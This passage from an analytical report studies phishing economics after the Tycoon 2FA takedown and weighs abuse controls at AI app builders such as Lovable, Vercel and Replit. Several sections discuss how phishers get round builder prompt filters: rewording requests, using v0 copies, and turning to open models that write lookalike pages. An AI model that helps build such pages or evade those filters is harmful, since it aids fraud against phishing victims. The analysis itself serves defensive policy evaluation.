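The police operation looks less important in Okta's data. *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* reports 11,199 Tycoon attempts in July 2025 against Microsoft customers who log in through Okta. The monthly count had already fallen 92%, to 885, by the month before the operation, and it rose in the weeks afterward. Okta sees a small part of the market, so a few campaigns can move its totals.

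Microsoft's one explanation for the low January figure is that it had disrupted RedVDS, a service many Tycoon customers used to send their emails. If that was the cause, disrupting RedVDS had a larger effect in its first month than seizing Tycoon's own domains did. The figure recovered about a third of the loss in February.

The steepest fall came in May, two months after the domain seizures, which may be partly because Tycoon had to change hosts. It had used Cloudflare to hide its pages from security researchers, and Cloudflare removed the projects involved during the operation. By late March Tycoon was moving to other hosts, and more than 40% of its new domains had Russian .ru addresses throughout the second quarter. Microsoft calls Tycoon's recovery slow. Tycoon could replace 300 domains for a few hundred dollars, but it was harder to find a host that protected its pages as well.

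KnowBe4's *The Tycoon 2FA Phishing Kit Has Evolved* (2026), which relies on research by the security company eSentire, said in May that Tycoon had resumed normal operations. This is compatible with Microsoft's count if the service was working again but had lost most of its customers.

### Where Tycoon's customers went

SecurityWeek, citing Barracuda data, reports that attacks using the four leading kits (Tycoon, Mamba 2FA, EvilProxy and Sneaky 2FA) rose from roughly 20 million to over 23 million after the operation. ITPro's *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out*, also citing Barracuda, reports that attacks using Tycoon fell by 77% but still exceeded two million a month, which implies nearly nine million a month before.

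SecurityWeek doesn't say whether the four-kit totals are also monthly. If they are, the other three kits went from about 11 million attacks to about 21 million, gaining more than Tycoon lost. Tycoon's share of the four would have dropped from about 43% to 9%. The 43% was itself well below Tycoon's earlier 89%, and that decline came before anyone seized a domain.

Microsoft reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that by June no service had replaced Tycoon at a comparable scale, and that far fewer customers had moved to other services than had used Tycoon. The two companies protect different customers, and Barracuda's post appeared in April, before the steepest part of the decline in Microsoft's data. Some of the extra attacks Barracuda saw may have come from a short-lived rush to other kits.

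Microsoft's data on CAPTCHA gate pages complicate both accounts. Messages leading to these pages fell from 11.9 million in March to 2.2 million in June, while Tycoon's share of the pages fell from 41% to 12%. If Tycoon's share of messages was the same as its share of pages, messages leading to other sellers' CAPTCHA pages fell by about 72%. Attackers switching from Tycoon to other sellers would have increased those messages. Either the operation also hurt Tycoon's rivals, perhaps because hosts became stricter, or March was an unusually busy month.

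The lull didn't last. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that phishing with CAPTCHA pages recovered in the third quarter and that email phishing as a whole rose sharply at the end of that quarter.

The operation was too small to noticeably change the overall total. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion email phishing threats in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6 billion in the second. Tycoon's messages fell by about 14 million between those quarters, 2% of the 700 million drop.

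Tycoon's customers had several ways to carry on after the seizures. Barracuda points out that many of them ran their own copies of its code, which the seizures didn't reach, and that rival kits had borrowed its features. It found one campaign that reused Tycoon's code, including the motivational comments that fill its pages, for device-code phishing. In this technique, the victim approves the attacker's login on the real site. KnowBe4 reports that Tycoon itself has added the technique. A shutdown can therefore push attackers towards a method that needs no copied page.

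Switching phishing kits is cheap. EvilProxy's last known price, $400 a month in 2022, is $50 more than Tycoon's. Spread over 50 sites, the difference adds $1 to the cost of each, so a site must stay up 8% longer to break even when delivery costs $5, and 2% longer when it costs $50.

The interruption may cost a phisher more than the price difference. In the cost model, a site that stays up for 14 hours earns $35 and costs $12 if delivery is cheap, so 50 sites make $1,150 a month. A phisher without a working kit for a week loses about $270, as much as five months of the price difference. Repeated shutdowns might therefore do more than a single large one. Trend Micro, which helped with the operation, similarly says that sustained pressure is necessary to keep attackers' costs high.

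### Lighthouse and its neighbours

In November 2025, Google sued the unnamed operators of Lighthouse in a federal court in New York. Lighthouse was a Chinese-language service that rented out pages for text-message scams, such as fake parcel and road-toll notices. Google announced within days that the service had shut down.

Lighthouse stopped quickly, much as Freenom did, but similar services kept operating. YY Lai Yu, a rented service, has offered its catalogue of more than 400 templates since the month Lighthouse stopped, though the timing may be a coincidence. The size of the effect on text-message phishing is unknown because there seems to be no published count from before and after the shutdown.

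Eleven months later, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies went after another group of Chinese-language sellers. Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) describes an interconnected set of kit operators and a marketplace that sold them tools. The group included YAM Store, which with its partners enabled a billion messages, all after Lighthouse had closed. Lighthouse's closure had not left a shortage of kits, whether or not its customers were among the buyers.

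### What carries over to AI app builders

AI app builders share several features with the registrars that phishers use most, most importantly a free first site. But phishers pay for each domain, while a $25 builder subscription spread over 50 sites costs 50 cents per site. Raising the subscription to $50 would add 50 cents per site, less than the 78 cents charged for the cheapest domain in the *INFERMAL* data. A $2 charge for each published site would add four times as much, but honest users would have to pay it too.

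Limits on free or discounted use may do little if opening another account is easy. Phishers bought 4,423 of the malicious domains, about 31%, through offers that limited the low price to one domain. The researchers think attackers may get round such limits by using software to open accounts. Free workspaces at an app builder have the same weakness.

Phishers may depend more on automated access to registrars than to app builders, because registering domains in bulk by hand is tedious. *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches* calls bulk registration a well-known tactic of cybercriminals. A builder already automates most of the work through its ordinary interface, so restricting its API would probably hinder a phisher less. In 2024, GoDaddy limited some API features to customers with a minimum number of domains or a paid membership. App builders could easily copy that rule, but its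 effect on abuse is unknown.

Refusing domain names that contained brand names made no measurable difference at the registrars, perhaps because only two of the 31 did it. This is weak evidence about app builders, because a builder can see the user's request and the finished page, while a registrar sees only the domain name.

If only one builder tightens its terms, a phisher can switch to another and still make a page in about half an hour, so the cost barely rises. If every builder tightened its terms, the phisher would have to return to earlier methods. Copying a popular brand's page would then take a free kit and $10 of labour, instead of $5 of labour with a builder. The break-even lifetime would grow by 50% if delivery costs $5 and by 9% if it costs $50. For a page that no kit covers and that takes five hours to code, the corresponding increases would be 450% and 82%.

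Those last two figures are upper limits. Coding agents and freely downloadable models can also write such pages, and no app builder controls them. Phishers who use them still need somewhere to host the page, and there are fewer hosts to choose from. In Kaspersky's count for the year to July 2026, Cloudflare Pages, Vercel, GitHub Pages and Netlify together had 62% of the phishing links on cloud platforms and decentralised networks. Acting together, those four could make free addresses harder or more expensive to get for more phishers than any single app builder could, at least until another free host became popular.

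## Controls at the AI app builders and the evidence for them

To misuse an AI app builder, a phisher has to open an account, get a page made, publish it and keep it online until victims arrive. The company running the builder can step in at each point. In the cost model, the labour for a page costs $5 with a builder, $10 with a free kit and $50 when coded by hand. A control therefore cancels the builder's advantage if it adds $5 to the cost of each working site, or $45 if no kit covers the brand.

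### Sign-up and payment checks

A sign-up check makes each account more expensive, which raises the phisher's setup cost c and the cost R of replacing a lost account. In 2025 some builders had almost no check. Unit 42 found phishing pages on a popular AI website builder that let anyone publish without confirming an email address or phone number.

Where a platform checks sign-ups, attackers can buy accounts or open them with software. If an account costs $3.20, the price one criminal shop charged for a ready-made social media account, a phisher who needs a new one for every site pays $8.20 a site, still less than the $10 for a free kit. If one account lasts for 50 sites, it adds about six cents to the cost of each. Sign-up checks therefore add little to a phisher's costs unless the platform also closes bad accounts quickly.

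Replit has described its sign-up problem more openly than most builders. According to Stytch's *Stopping fraudsters at signup*, Replit faced large waves of automated sign-ups, and its free hosting attracted people who wanted to mine cryptocurrency or run phishing sites. One of its engineers concluded that blocking these users at sign-up would spare his team the later abuse. Stytch, which sells the screening software that Replit bought, describes the total of blocked attempts only as "a sizable number".

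Lovable told Proofpoint in 2025 that it planned account-level protections for that autumn, but it doesn't seem to have published any results. A payment check would affect only phishers who want a paid plan, because Lovable and v0 both let people publish for free. Phishers who steal cards may also be able to pay with them.

### Refusing the request

Since July 2025, Lovable has tried to detect malicious projects while users are still describing them. Andriushchenko (2025), Lovable's head of security, reported in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* that the system checked content against more than a dozen company policies and blocked about 1,000 projects a day. Lovable's *Enterprise Grade Security for Everyone* instead reports 10,000 malicious prompts prevented a day under more than 20 policies. The two figures can't show a trend, because one project can take many prompts. Neither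 figure counts only phishing, because Lovable's rules also ban malware, pornography, harassment and much else.

If each attempt takes five minutes and a phisher's time is worth $10 an hour, a refusal costs the phisher 83 cents. The builder would then have to refuse six out of seven requests before a free kit became as cheap. For a brand that no kit covers, it would have to refuse 54 out of 55, or 98%. These rates assume that every new attempt has the same chance of success. A filter that recognised a bank's name however the user phrased the request would stop most people sooner.

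Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Lovable's filter works. SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise* reports that abuse grew despite the new protections, but it describes campaigns that Proofpoint saw between February and July 2025, most of which came before the protections. The brief, which CISO2CISO reposted, also reports that Guardio Labs made a malicious site on Lovable without any warning from the platform. This is better evidence, but it was one trial, and Guardio has not published a new benchmark score for Lovable since.

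Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026) treat a one-to-one copy of a known site, with the company's name and logo, as malicious. They also ban fake investment offers, fake coupons and false banking services. The ban on copies is much easier to enforce because software can compare a page with the original. An invented investment firm has no original, so automated checks are likely to be weakest on the sites where an AI builder saves fraudsters the most work.

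### Scanning at publication and afterwards

Later in 2025 Lovable began sending its users' sites through a scanner made by Guardio, the company whose benchmark had given Lovable the worst score of three products. Guardio says the scanner looks for phishing, scams and "bridge pages", which lead to another, malicious site, so it should cover gate pages too. CTech's *Vibe coding unicorn Lovable and Israel's Guardio partner* contrasts the scanner with older tools that rely on a site's reputation and often miss new sites.

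Phishers publish a page before they send out messages, so a page that fails the scan wastes their labour but no money on delivery. If the scan catches half of all phishing pages, it blocks one for every page that gets through. This adds $5 to the cost of each working site, which would cancel the builder's advantage over a free kit. For a brand with no free kit, the scan would have to catch 90% to cancel the advantage. These rates are lower than the refusal rates needed for the same effect, because a blocked page wastes half an hour and a refused request only a few minutes. If the phisher can alter a blocked project in six minutes, the scan has to catch five pages out of six to cancel the advantage over the kit.

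Guardio also says that Lovable is preventing "millions of harmful site visits". It gives no period or method, and visits to sites that never opened can't be counted. At the cost model's 140 visits per site (ten an hour for 14 hours), blocking 1,000 projects a day would prevent about a million visits a week. The claim is therefore possible, but only if every blocked project was malicious and would have found victims. Because Guardio sells the scanner, the figure needs more support than this calculation.

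A scan at publication can't catch changes made to the page later. Lovable also told Proofpoint that it had begun scanning published projects every day, which shortens the lifetime L. If a phishing site would otherwise last 14 hours, and a scan that never misses arrives at a random point in a 24-hour cycle, the average lifetime falls to about ten hours. That would cancel the saving from cheap replacement pages when new delivery costs $50, but not when it costs $5 or nothing. A scan every four hours would cut the average to two hours and cancel the saving in all three cases. If the four-hourly scan caught only half the phishing sites, the average would be eight hours.

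### Copying, badges and custom domains

Lovable's privacy changes of November 2025 and April 2026 stopped strangers from copying a phishing project unless its owner allowed it. In the model, the second phisher now pays $5 for a page instead of $1. The original phisher can still copy the project, so the change does not slow that person in making replacement pages. Groups can also share projects among themselves. Nobody has published a count of how often fraudsters copied projects before the change. One drawback is that outsiders can no longer inspect a suspicious project and trace other sites to it, as Proofpoint did with the fake UPS page.

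The "Edit with Lovable" badge should lower r, the share of visitors who submit usable data, by making a fake bank page less believable, though nobody has measured by how much. A phisher can remove the badge with the $25 plan, which is worth buying for that purpose if the resulting increase in r brings in more money than the plan costs.

| Sites on one $25 plan | Fall in r that makes removal worthwhile, S = $5 | Fall in r that makes removal worthwhile, S = $50 |
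|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 31% |
| 50 | 5% | 1% |

If the badge put off a tenth of victims, a phisher with 50 sites would therefore pay to remove it, at 50 cents a site, but a phisher with one site would not. The badge may not matter on a gate page, which asks for no password.

The effect of charging for custom domains is even less certain. The charge raises c for phishers who want an address resembling the bank's, but it also pushes phishers towards the free subdomain, which others prefer because mail filters tend to trust it.

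### Reports and bans

Platforms often learn about fraudulent sites from outside reports after the sites are online. In its *Phishing/Fraud Report*, Lovable promises to act within 24 hours on confirmed violations, with priority for active phishing. It does not say how long confirmation takes, and its rules warn that it will not review incomplete reports. In a May 2026 case covered by Axios, Lovable said that RedAccess's report had left out the addresses it needed to investigate some of the findings, though Lovable had begun removing the brand-impersonation sites.

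Andriushchenko reported that Lovable's staff removed more than 300 sites in two weeks of August 2025, or about 21 a day. Many of these may belong to the group of hundreds of domains that Proofpoint described, in which case Lovable usually removed far fewer sites a day.

Vercel has published the most detailed figures, in a report under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It reports acting on 8,460 phishing cases, excluding those it classifies separately as cryptocurrency phishing. It found 3,851 of them (46%) itself and learned of the other 4,609 from outside. Across all subjects, not only phishing, 92% of the external reports that led to action came by email and 3% through the automated channel for reporters.

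Vercel suspended the service in 4,443 phishing cases, restricted who could see the content in 411, and restricted the account in 3,606. These add up to exactly 8,460, the total number of phishing cases, so Vercel seems to have recorded one outcome per case. If so, the account stayed open in at most 57% of cases, since a suspension may also close the account. Removing a site only shortens L, while closing the account also raises R.

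Vercel doesn't give the reporting period, the number of reports it rejected or left unanswered, or how long it took to act on reports. It explains that it would have shown the median time by country but doesn't record where reporters are. *What has to happen for Vercel to eliminate phishing pages*, a forum post by dbabbitt-6465 (2025), describes a company security team with six reports still pending from 30 May. A Vercel employee replied on 30 June. People whose reports go smoothly rarely post about it, so this is evidence only that some reports are delayed.

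Netlify and Replit don't appear to have published any counts. neodan's post, *Multiple Domains on Your Network Used in Phising Scam*, describes an email that never arrived at what the Netlify user took to be the company's fraud address. Netlify's staff opened a ticket after seeing the post. Replit takes reports through its site and by email, and has a process of warnings and bans. Replit's *Shared responsibility model* leaves much of the fixing of published apps to their owners. That suits an honest owner whose app leaks data, but only the warnings and bans can help against a phishing site.

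Account bans also serve purposes unrelated to phishing. CommunityOne's *Lovable Enforces Credit Abuse Policy* repeats a notice from May 2026 that people who buy Lovable credits from third parties will lose their accounts and projects. The policy may hinder phishers who want cheap credits, but Lovable presents it as a way to protect its users from scams.

### Counts without a baseline

A count of blocked projects shows only how often a filter acted. It may rise because the filter improved, more abusers arrived, or the company widened its rules. The count doesn't show what abusers did after they were blocked, and someone who rewords a request ten times may be counted ten times.

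The number of honest projects is roughly known. Anthropic's *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude* gives more than 200,000 new projects a day, while The Next Web reported about a million a week in June 2026, or 143,000 a day. The 1,000 projects blocked each day are less than 1% of either figure. There is no figure for the malicious projects that got through.

No builder has published data on abuse before and after it introduced a control, and outside data can't easily fill the gap. The fake CAPTCHA campaigns that Trend Micro tracked subsided after April 2025 and picked up again in August. Lovable introduced its filter in July, so the filter would look effective if July were compared with April and ineffective if July were compared with August. Trend Micro's trend also covers three platforms, and Lovable's filter applied to only one of them.

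Cloudflare, a comparable host, has the closest thing to a proper series of figures. It published them for both halves of 2024, the year it automated much of its phishing handling.

| Phishing on Cloudflare | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 143,097 | 170,390 |
| Reports acted on | 34,342 | 51,859 |
| Actions on Cloudflare's own initiative | 0 | 385,385 |
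| Appeals and counter-notices | 85 | 456 |

Cloudflare went from acting only on reports to finding most cases itself, which suggests that a large host can make this change within months, though the jump from zero may partly reflect a new way of counting. Outside reports still rose by 19%. If the scanning had driven phishers away, those reports should have fallen, unless people had also become more willing to report.

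The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish content moderation figures at least once a year. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026. The common format will make builders easier to compare, but yearly totals will still not show what an attacker paid.

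### Copies of v0 and the value of a trusted address

These controls may well matter little, because phishers can get the same page elsewhere. De la Hoz points out that public code libraries on GitHub contain direct copies of the v0 application, along with guides for building similar tools. Vercel cannot refuse requests made to those copies. Freely downloadable models can also write the page. Ji and colleagues found that pages from the uncensored models resembled the originals almost equally closely whether the prompt openly asked for a phishing site or only for a lookalike. Phishing kits also remain on sale, including BlueKit, which according to Malwarebytes gives criminals account-hijacking tools in ten minutes.

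Under the cost model, this substitution looks cheap. The six small open models in the PhishGen study produced working pages 28.8% of the time. At 83 cents of labour per try, a working page costs $2.89, compared with $1.18 for Gemini, the commercial model used in the earlier example. If a refusal makes a phisher switch from Gemini to one of the open models, each page therefore costs about $1.70 more, plus any income lost because a less convincing copy fools fewer victims. Setting up a copy of v0 or a local model also takes some skill, which the novices who gain most from builders may not have.

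But a copy of v0 doesn't come with an address on Vercel's domain, so the phisher still needs a host. De la Hoz observed attackers keeping every part of a phishing site on one trusted platform, apparently to look legitimate and avoid detection. For gate pages, the attacker wants little from the builder except the address. The platform controls who gets one of its addresses and for how long, and open-source copies of its builder don't change that.

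This reply seems right about where the builders have influence, and it favours scanning and removal over refusing requests. Refusal blocks only one way of making the page, while scanning and removal apply to any page on the platform, including one that the phisher wrote with another tool and uploaded. The reply is weaker, however, because trusted addresses are not very scarce. Many hosts offer free ones, and a phisher needs only one host that checks carelessly, like the builder that published sites without verifying an email address. A platform can protect the reputation of its own domain without making phishing much more expensive overall.

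The hosts also do not yet make full use of the power they have. Outsiders found more than half of the phishing that Vercel acted on. VPN Central's *Threat actors use Vercel AI tools to create realistic phishing sites* notes that attackers can put a page back up after a removal, which is easier if their account is still open.

### Honest users caught by the controls

Every control also falls on people who have done nothing wrong, and because they are so numerous, a small error rate affects many of them. Take a million new projects a week and suppose that 0.5% are malicious. A filter that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.3% of the honest ones would block

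0.8 × 5,000 + 0.003 × 995,000 = 4,000 + 2,985 = 6,985 projects a week

That is close to the 1,000 a day that Lovable reported, and 43% of the blocked projects would be legitimate. A filter that made no mistakes would produce the same daily total if 0.7% of projects were malicious. The total therefore can't show whether the filter is accurate.

Appeals give some indication of wrong decisions. Appeals to Cloudflare rose more than fivefold between the two halves of 2024, but fell from about 25 to about 10 per 10,000 actions it took on phishing. Automation doesn't seem to have made Cloudflare's decisions much worse, though these figures leave out users who don't appeal, such as those who give up and move to another host. Lovable has an appeal form but hasn't published the number of appeals.

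*Publish wizard stuck in infinite loop* (H_K4, 2026) is one complaint about a possible mistake at Google AI Studio, another service that builds apps from requests. From 20 October 2026, Google's system rejected updates to H_K4's app with the message "Suspicious activity detected", while the old version stayed online. H_K4 stopped trying for fear of triggering further restrictions. The cause is unknown, and the block may have been correct, but a developer with a running business could lose a good deal from a block like this.

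False reports can also harm honest users. The *Transparency Report Update* (2026) from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, covers the second half of 2025 and reports that abuse of the copyright takedown process continues and that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit such rules. Removing sites faster, with less checking, makes false reports more effective.

A smaller drawback of Lovable's ban on copies of well-known sites is that it lists no exception for someone who rebuilds a famous page to learn design. If an organisation follows Proofpoint's advice to allow services like Lovable only by exception, its employees can't open an honest shop or charity page on lovable.app without one. A builder that removes phishing quickly protects its honest customers from this kind of blocking, as well as protecting phishing victims.

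### How strong the evidence is for each control

No one has measured how any control at an AI app builder affects attackers' costs. Lovable and Vercel have disclosed how often they act, but this does not show what phishers lost. The ranking below therefore starts with controls that researchers or companies have measured at comparable suppliers, such as free hosts and domain registrars.

| Control | Term of the cost model | Best available evidence | Strength |
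|---|---|---|---|
| Removal after reports | Shortens L | Three free website hosts removed about 60% of reported phishing sites, against about 10% at 14 others; Cloudflare cut its response from days to under an hour | Measured at comparable hosts |
| Repeated scanning | Shortens L | Cloudflare's own-initiative actions went from 0 to 385,385 in half a year | Activity measured at a comparable host, effect on phishers unknown |
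| Account bans | Raise R | The three faster hosts usually closed the account too | Measured only together with fast removal |
| Sign-up checks | Raise c and R | Registrars with email or phone checks had 70% fewer malicious domains in one model and no clear difference in another | Measured at registrars, with conflicting results |
| Scanning at publication | Raises c | Statements by Lovable and Guardio | Plausible only |
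| Refusing requests | Raises c | Counts of blocked projects and prompts; registrars that refused brand names showed no measurable benefit | Plausible only |
| Paid custom domains | Raise c | Cheaper domains attract more abuse at registrars, but phishers can use the free subdomain instead | Plausible only |
| Limits on copying projects | Raise c for other phishers | None | Plausible only |
| Visible badge | Lowers r | None | Plausible only |

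Scanning at publication ranks low because the only evidence for it comes from the company that sells the scanner and the company that uses it. It could deserve a much higher rank, since it can stop a site before it has any victims, whichever tool made the page. Lovable could raise its rank by publishing the share of confirmed phishing sites that had passed the scan.

Sign-up checks are the hardest control to assess, because the results from registrars conflict. At a builder, their effect would also depend on whether it bans phishers' accounts, because a phisher who keeps an account has to pass the check only once.
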